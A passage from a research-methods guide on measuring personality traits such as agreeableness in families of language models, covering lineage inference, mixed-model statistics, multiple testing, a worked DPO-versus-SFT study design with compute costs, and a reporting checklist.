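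These results justify including a teacher term when analysing a panel, especially where teacher and student share a base model. They also matter when a model generates the tuning data. If a prompted "agreeable" model writes one dataset and people write the comparison dataset, the copies tuned on them may differ because of traits the text doesn't express. The comparison dataset should therefore come from the same model without the prompt.

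### Finding out which models are related

Developers' documentation of a model's parents is often incomplete and sometimes wrong. The PolyPythia suite includes models that were meant to differ only in their starting parameters. Tang and colleagues found that the released models didn't have different starting parameters, and they had to train new ones. Anyone who had relied on the documentation would have attributed the models' similarity to the robustness of training.

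Researchers can check whether open-weight models are related by comparing their parameters. Tuning usually changes each parameter only slightly, so a tuned model's matrices remain almost identical to its parent's. Two models that started from different random values show hardly any match, even if they were trained on the same text. A merged model resembles several parents. The comparison is straightforward only when the models have matrices of the same shape, and pruning or reordering a network's units can hide the relationship. Comparing parameters also can't identify a model's teacher, because distillation trains a model on the teacher's outputs and doesn't copy its parameters.

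For closed models, outputs are the only evidence of shared ancestry. Two models that make the same rare mistakes or give similar probabilities to unusual words may be related, but they may also have been trained on the same text. Shao and colleagues' classifier identified known services from their questionnaire answers about four times in five, but it doesn't show which models those services were built from. The outputs used to infer lineage should also be separate from the trait scores. Otherwise the analysis will class models as related because they have similar agreeableness scores, then treat that similarity as evidence that agreeableness is inherited. Jäger avoids this by building his tree from basic vocabulary, which he doesn't use as an outcome.

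Error rates for methods that infer ancestry have to be measured on cases where the ancestry is known. Jäger's tree of languages placed 59 of the 84 established families with at least four members each on its own branch, but it split the Afro-Asiatic languages in one sample into seven groups. The same check for language models would use suites of models with reliable records of their ancestry. It should also include unrelated models trained on similar data, since these are the hardest to tell from relatives.

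Even a low error rate can produce many false links. Fifty models in ten families of five form 1,225 pairs, of which only 100 are related. A method that detects 95% of related pairs and wrongly links 5% of unrelated ones would report 95 true links and about 56 false ones. With a false-positive rate of 1%, it would report about 11 false links. Inferred lineage is therefore better used to check a result that already rests on documented families than as the only basis for grouping.

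### A mixed model for trait scores

A mixed model combines fixed effects, which estimate specific differences such as tuned minus base, with random effects, which estimate how much a set of things varies. For one answer, it could be

score = μ + βx + F + M + R + I + P + (M × I) + (M × P) + noise

Here μ is the overall average and x codes the factor under study, for example as 0 for a base model and 1 for a tuned one. F is the effect of the family, M of the model within the family, R of the training run (the seed), I of the item and P of the prompt. The bracketed terms let items and prompts affect models differently. For a panel with distilled or merged models, separate base, teacher and dataset terms can replace F.

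| Question | Term |
|---|---|
| Do tuned models score higher than base models? | β |
| How much do families differ? | Variance of F |
| Does this model differ from others in its family? | M |
| Would another training run give the same score? | Variance of R |
| Would other items rank the models differently? | Variance of M × I |
| Would another wording rank the models differently? | Variance of M × P |

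If x varies within families, as tuning does, its effect may also differ between families, so the statistical model needs a family-specific slope for x. Omitting this slope forces the effect to be the same in every family and makes the standard error of β too small. For models with a single training run, R can't be separated from M unless repeated runs of similar models provide a rough estimate of R's size.

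The analysis also needs a term for response bias. With recoded answers, a model × keying term, with forward items coded +1 and reverse items coded −1, estimates the bias separately from the trait.

The mixed model also shows why more samples per item can't replace more models. Suppose that the variance is 0.06 between families, 0.04 between models in a family and 0.25 between repeated answers, and leave the items and prompts aside. The variance of the panel average is then

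0.06 / families + 0.04 / models + 0.25 / answers

With ten families of five models and ten answers per model, the standard error is 0.085. Collecting 1,000 answers per model reduces it only to 0.082. Adding ten more families of five, still with ten answers per model, reduces it to 0.060. The extra answers are mainly useful for comparing two particular products.

### Few families

A mixed model estimates the variance between families poorly when there are few families. With five families, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation between them runs from about 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. The software may even estimate this standard deviation as zero, in which case the analysis treats all the language models as unrelated. Researchers shouldn't take a zero estimate as evidence that ancestry doesn't matter.

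A simple analysis is often safer. The researcher computes one number per family, such as the average difference between tuned and base models, and tests those numbers. With five families, the 95% confidence interval extends 2.8 standard errors on either side of the average instead of the usual 2, because there is so little evidence. The researcher can also treat the families as fixed and make claims only about them, but then can't test the effect of anything that is constant within a family, such as the developer's country, because the family effects absorb it completely.

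### Several traits

Testing five independent traits at the 0.05 level gives a 23% chance of at least one false positive, and testing twenty gives a 64% chance. Suppose five traits have p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.020, 0.030 and 0.20. The Bonferroni correction compares each one with 0.05/5, so only the smallest counts as significant. Holm's method compares the smallest with 0.05/5, the next smallest with 0.05/4 and so on until one fails, so two traits count as significant. Holm's method protects equally well against any false positive, so there is little reason to use Bonferroni.

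The Benjamini–Hochberg method would accept four results. It limits the expected share of false results among those accepted, which suits an exploratory study where a few errors are tolerable. A paper that claims one particular trait differs should use Holm's method.

These methods analyse each trait separately, but four of the five traits in Zierahn and colleagues' panel were nearly the same trait. Training can also change several traits together. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that student models sometimes acquire related preferences along with their teacher's, and that these fall into clusters.

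A permutation test allows for such links between traits. To compare open and closed families, for example, the researcher shuffles the labels "open" and "closed" among the families many times, keeping each family's trait scores together, and records the largest standardised difference on any trait after each shuffle. An observed difference is significant if it exceeds 95% of these maxima. Shuffling labels among individual models would again treat related models as independent. With three families on each side, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.05 if the researcher predicted the direction of the difference and 0.10 otherwise.

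### Deciding in advance and dropping families

Grouping models involves choices that can change the result, such as whether a Llama model distilled from R1 belongs with Llama or with DeepSeek. Preregistration means publishing these choices before collecting scores. The plan should list the exact models and their assumed parents, the main trait and contrast, the rules for excluding models, and the correction for multiple tests. It should also say which random effects to drop first if the software can't estimate all of them, because researchers will otherwise choose after seeing which analysis gives the clearer result.

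After the main analysis, the researcher should repeat it with each family left out in turn. Suppose that tuning changed agreeableness by 0.0, 0.0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 in six families, an average of 0.22. The average stays between 0.22 and 0.26 if any of the first five is left out, but falls to 0.08 without the last. That family's result may be genuine, so it should stay in the main analysis. But the paper should report a large effect in one family and small ones in the others, because the average describes nearly all of them poorly.

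Leaving out one developer's models at a time doesn't show whether a result depends on a shared teacher model. If 12 of 50 models, from four companies, all learned from one model's outputs, removing any one company still leaves the other three companies' models in the analysis. Researchers should therefore also leave out, in turn, all the models trained on each teacher's outputs or on each widely used tuning dataset, as far as the records allow.

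## A complete study design, worked through

The planned study tests whether preference optimisation with DPO raises a model's agreeableness more than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the same preferred answers does. All scores, limits and sample sizes are illustrative unless a source is named.

Theory allows the answer to go either way. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derive the model that minimises the DPO loss when a prompt's preferred and rejected answers are independent draws:

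new probability ∝ old probability × (share of preferred answers / share of rejected answers)^(1/β)

Suppose that 60% of the preferred answers and 50% of the rejected ones are warm. SFT on the preferred answers moves a model towards giving warm answers 60% of the time, while DPO with a β of 0.1 moves a model from 50% to about 98%. But if 60% of the rejected answers are warm too, DPO leaves the model at 50%, and the SFT copy ends up warmer. The study needs a two-sided test because either copy could end up warmer.

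Pan and colleagues also compared SFT with DPO, though only on ability tests. They gave one copy of Tülu 3 8B further SFT on the best available answers to a set of prompts. They trained another copy with DPO, using the same best answers as the preferred ones and answers the model wrote during training as the rejected ones. Across five tests, the two copies differed by at most 1.8 points. When the rejected answers were instead fixed and of the worst quality, DPO beat continued SFT by 5.1 points on a truthfulness test and 3.2 on a knowledge test. Any advantage of DPO evidently depends on which answers it rejects.

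### Models and training runs

The researcher chooses four base models from separate developers: Olmo 3 7B, Apertus 1.5 8B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 4B. *Represented but misread* (2026) uses six base models from the same four developers, but two are OLMo models, which this design would count as one family. Comparing two tuned copies of one base model controls for its corpus, size and architecture, but does not show how the result would vary across pretraining runs.

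The researcher uses two SFT datasets, WildChat and Alpaca, to test whether the effect of DPO depends on the tuning before it. The researcher cuts WildChat to 46,801 training examples, the same number as Alpaca, so that SFT takes the same number of steps on each. The answers in both datasets come from OpenAI models, so the study doesn't test what happens after SFT on answers that people wrote.

With three seeds for each combination, the design needs 4 × 2 × 3 = 24 SFT runs. The researcher then trains two copies of each model further, one with DPO on preference pairs and the other with SFT on the preferred answers alone, which makes 48 final models. Both copies get the same prompts in the same order for the same number of steps. A third copy, trained further on the original SFT data to show the effect of longer training alone, would bring the total to 72.

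The preference pairs come from UltraFeedback, which has 60,908 pairs in the version Bhatia and colleagues used. Its ratings cover helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction following, but not warmth. Before training, the researcher has raters score both answers in 500 pairs for agreeableness without knowing which one the dataset prefers. If the preferred and rejected answers are equally agreeable, the researcher could learn little about DPO from a null result, because the pairs would contain no difference in agreeableness to train on. Standard preference data barely moved stances in *Value Drifts* for the same reason.

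Giving every family the same learning rate would not treat them equally. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), OLMo 2 needed much higher learning rates than those in an existing recipe for Llama 3.1. Published DPO settings also vary widely. Bhatia and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00001 and a β of 0.1, while *WildTrace* (2026) trains Olmo 3 7B with a learning rate of 0.000001 and a β of 5. The two β values may not be comparable, because some versions of DPO average the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens and others sum them. This study fixes β at 0.1 and tries three learning rates for each family and method.

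The rule for choosing among the rates must not use the trait scores. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) selects settings by how often the trained model's answers beat the SFT model's on held-out prompts. That would work here, but if the judge scores warm answers higher, the rule will favour settings that produce them. Using the same rule for both methods reduces this problem, and publishing the agreeableness score at every rate lets readers see how much the choice mattered.

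### Measures

The main measure is a balanced questionnaire with 40 new agreeableness items, which the researcher gives to each model one at a time. The researcher first tests the items on released assistants playing a considerate and an inconsiderate person, and drops any that don't separate the two roles. Another 20 balanced items measure conscientiousness. If both scores rise equally, the models have probably learned to describe themselves favourably.

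Sycophancy looks unsuitable as the main behavioural task, though it is an obvious choice. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* used persona prompts to vary agreeableness and found that the correlation between agreeableness and flattery was 0.87 in Llama 3.1 8B and −0.48 in GPT-OSS 20B. Qwen 3 0.6B flattered the user under every persona, so its score had no room to rise.

This study uses 20 new scenarios about giving something up for someone else. In one, the model plays the owner of a repair workshop who has ten spare hours and chooses how many to offer a neighbour whose stockroom has flooded. The model's score is the average share it gives away across the scenarios. A follow-up question asks what the owner would lose by helping, since a model might give more only because it overlooked the loss.

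There are 40 comprehension items. Twenty are plainly true or false statements, which give c, the share of answers that reflect the item. The other 20 ask what a considerate person would agree with.

The capability check has 2,000 reading questions and 200 free answers that raters score for fluency. The free answers are included because DPO can damage a model's writing while improving its choices, and a questionnaire with only numeric answers would not show the damage. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) tuned a model to refuse harmful requests in Hausa. After SFT alone, raters judged 32–45% of its refusals to be of medium or high quality. DPO then reduced refusals of harmless requests, but 94–95% of the model's refusals after DPO were of low quality.

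Every question appears in five wordings and two option orders, fixed before any scoring. The 48 models share one chat template, unlike released assistants, because the researcher did all the tuning. The researcher also gives the same tests to the 24 SFT models and the four base models. Excluding the capability check, 140 questions in ten versions for 76 models produce 106,400 answers, which take much less compute than the training.

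### Failures that stop the analysis

The researcher publishes these limits before the main runs.

| Check | Illustrative limit | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness gap between preferred and rejected answers | At least 0.2 points on a five-point scale | Change the preference data before training |
| Comprehension | c of at least 0.8, and 15 of 20 trait questions right | Exclude both copies in the pair |
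| Probability of a valid answer | At least 0.9, and within 0.05 between copies | Report refusals, with no trait score for the pair |
| Reading accuracy, DPO minus control | Whole 95% interval within 2 points of zero | Don't attribute the result to the trait |
| Forward and reverse items scored separately | Not more than 0.1 points on opposite sides of zero | Report the separate results, with no claim about agreeableness |
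| Usable pairs | At least four of six in each family | Drop the family |

Dropping even one family makes the main test impractical. With three families, the average difference would have to exceed 2.5 times the standard deviation between families to be statistically significant, and few real effects would be that large. If the failures are mostly DPO copies, that is itself a finding, and the remaining pairs are no longer a fair sample.

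### Analysing four families, or eight

For each family, the researcher subtracts the control's agreeableness score from the DPO copy's in all six pairs and averages the results. This leaves four numbers. A mixed model of all the answers can be a secondary analysis, but the main test is

t = average difference / (s / √4)

where s is the standard deviation of the four family differences. With three degrees of freedom, the two-sided 5% threshold is 3.18, so the average must exceed 3.18/2, or about 1.6 times s. With eight families the threshold falls to 2.36, and the average has to exceed only 0.84 times s. If the true average effect equals the true standard deviation between families, four families will detect it about 29% of the time and eight about 68%.

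Doubling the number of seeds requires the same number of training runs as doubling the number of families, but it improves the study's sensitivity far less. If the true effect has a standard deviation of 0.08 between families, and the difference between paired copies has a standard deviation of 0.10 between seeds, the original design can detect an average difference of about 0.14 points. Using six seeds instead of three would lower that to 0.135, while using eight families instead of four would lower it to 0.075. Llama, Mistral, SmolLM2 and InternLM2 are candidates for the four additional families.

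Four families are therefore enough only if the effect is large and consistent. A researcher who expects a modest effect should drop one SFT dataset to make room for more families, even though the researcher could then no longer test whether the dataset matters.

### Three possible results

The table gives invented differences in agreeableness between the DPO copies and the controls.

| Result | Family A | Family B | Family C | Family D | Average | 95% interval |
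|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO adds to the control | +0.25 | +0.10 | +0.18 | +0.07 | +0.15 | +0.02 to +0.28 |
| DPO adds little or nothing | +0.05 | −0.03 | +0.02 | 0.00 | +0.01 | −0.04 to +0.06 |
| Families disagree | +0.40 | +0.30 | −0.20 | −0.10 | +0.10 | −0.37 to +0.57 |

If the results match the top row, DPO with these pairs and settings raised self-reported agreeableness more than imitation did. The researcher can say that the DPO models also act more agreeably only if they gave away more in the scenarios. They may well not have, since questionnaires predicted behaviour poorly in *The Personality Illusion*. If conscientiousness rose by a similar amount, that would suggest that DPO made the models describe themselves more flatteringly in general, rather than changing agreeableness alone.

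The middle row supports a claim of no meaningful difference, provided that the researcher chose the smallest effect that matters beforehand. If that threshold was 0.10, the whole interval lies between −0.10 and 0.10. How to interpret the null result depends on the SFT models' scores before the continuation. If they scored 3.2 and both copies now score 3.6, further SFT was enough to produce the rise. If the copies still score 3.2, this preference stage doesn't affect agreeableness with either method.

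The average in the bottom row is not significant, but that doesn't mean DPO has no effect. If the six differences within a family have a standard deviation of 0.10, each family's average has a standard error of only 0.04, so the effects in families A and C are much too large to be noise. DPO seems to affect each base model differently, and the average doesn't describe any of them. The researcher can look for a reason, such as how warm each model was before DPO, but with four families any explanation is a hypothesis to test in the next study.

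### Cheaper versions

A researcher who can't train 48 models can compare checkpoints from before and after a developer's own DPO stage. *Answering in the User's Variety* lists ten such pairs. Nine come from the Allen Institute for AI and are built on OLMo or Llama, and the tenth is Zephyr, which is built on Mistral. Adding Apertus 1.5 and SmolLM2 brings the number of model families to five. Apertus went through reinforcement learning before DPO, so its "before" checkpoint is the one from the end of the reinforcement-learning stage.

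With five families, the average must reach 1.24 standard deviations, which is slightly easier than with four. But without the preferred-answers control, the results can support only the weaker claim that these developers' DPO stages raised agreeableness by a certain amount.

Adding that control takes little compute if the developer has released the preference data. The researcher trains one pre-DPO checkpoint per family on the preferred answers alone, which requires five runs instead of 72. With one run per family, any single difference could be due to the seed, and the developer's training settings may not suit the control. Even so, the researcher probably learns more for the compute used than with any other design here.

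Nobody outside the company can isolate the preference stage of a closed endpoint, so the researcher has to ask a different question. They can test one endpoint from each of several companies on three dates, using the same questionnaire, scenarios and prompts. The results support only a descriptive claim, that on those dates one service's questionnaire answers were more agreeable than another's, or that it gave more away in the scenarios.

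### What the study would cost

Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, measured the computing time for each stage of Olmo 3. For the 7B model, instruction SFT took 167 hours on one H100 processor (or the equivalent on many), and DPO took 225. The four base models here average just under 7 billion parameters, so these figures carry over roughly. If each control run costs as much as a DPO run, which is generous because it processes one answer per prompt instead of two, the main study needs

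24 × 167 + 48 × 225 = 14,808 hours

Trying three learning rates once for each family and method adds 12 SFT runs and 24 continuations, for a total of about 22,200 hours.

EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports a transaction price of $2.74 for mid-October 2026 and a median advertised price of $3.53. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* reports $4.50 at one provider from 1 October. At these prices, the study would cost between $61,000 and $100,000.

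The real figure should be much lower, because the datasets are smaller than Olmo 3's. Three passes through 46,801 examples, each up to 2,048 tokens long, come to at most 288 million tokens, about a sixth of the 1.7 billion in Olmo 3's instruction data. *Reasoning with OmniThought* (2025) reports that its shorter experiments took five to six hours for SFT and two for DPO on eight A800 processors. At those speeds, the whole plan would take about 2,900 processor-hours, or $8,000 at the H100 transaction price. Timing one run of each kind would narrow the range.

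Failed runs are the main risk to the budget. Morrison and colleagues found that 93% of the SFT compute and 97% of the DPO compute for Olmo 3 went to experiments and failures, not the final models. A trait study can avoid most of this by reusing an existing recipe, but it should still budget for repeat runs. Rising GPU prices can also make a grant budget out of date before the work starts. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026.

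Larger models would cost much more. The main runs alone would take 52,700 hours, or about $144,000, based on Morrison and colleagues' figures for the 32B model. The five control runs in the checkpoint version would cost at most $3,100.

### What to report

Several guidelines cover parts of such a study. The GUIDE-LLM checklist, reproduced in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), is for behavioural science, including studies of the models themselves. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) provides a preregistration template and example code. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) separates requirements from recommendations and marks the items that apply only to fine-tuning. *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence* (2025) recommends reporting when and how researchers accessed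 each model, with a summary of the other models, prompts and settings they tried.

Other formats are for evaluations more generally. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) has a template for chemical and biological tests, and *Evaluation Cards* (2026) combines results with information about the benchmark and allows incomplete entries. A researcher could start from GUIDE-LLM and add the details needed to compare model families, mainly lineage and training settings.

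The exact code matters because two researchers could report the same program, data and learning rate and still have trained their models differently. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) used the Allen Institute's public training code, which averaged the loss over tokens by default, while the institute's own logged run for OLMo 2 1B summed it. Averaging within each batch gives a token more weight when the batch contains short answers.

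The table is a one-page report form, with illustrative entries for this study.

| Item | What to report | Entry for this study |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Contrast, main trait, smallest effect of interest | DPO minus SFT on preferred answers; agreeableness; 0.10 points |
| Model identifiers and dates | Full name, snapshot and download date; for endpoints, version, date of each call and mode of access | allenai/Olmo-3-1025-7B, swiss-ai/Apertus-v1.5-8B-base, and the Qwen and Gemma base models, each with snapshot and date |
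| Known lineage | Parents, teachers, merges and shared datasets, with the evidence for each | No documented common parent; answers in both SFT datasets come from OpenAI models |
| Data access | Which training data readers can inspect | Pretraining data open for Olmo and Apertus only; all tuning data open |
| Training settings | Examples, steps, batch size, learning rates tried and chosen, β, loss averaging, seeds, full tuning or LoRA | One row for each of the 72 main runs, plus the learning-rate trials |
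| Prompts | Full text, chat template, system prompt, option orders, temperature or probability scoring | Five wordings, two option orders, probability scoring |
| Missing answers | Refusals and unreadable answers separately, by model and trait, before any retry | Probability of a valid answer for each model |
| Exclusions | Limits set in advance, models and items dropped, result with and without them | 1 of 24 pairs dropped for low comprehension |
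| Code | Repository version, exact commands, software versions, item-level answers | Training and scoring commands; all 106,400 answers |
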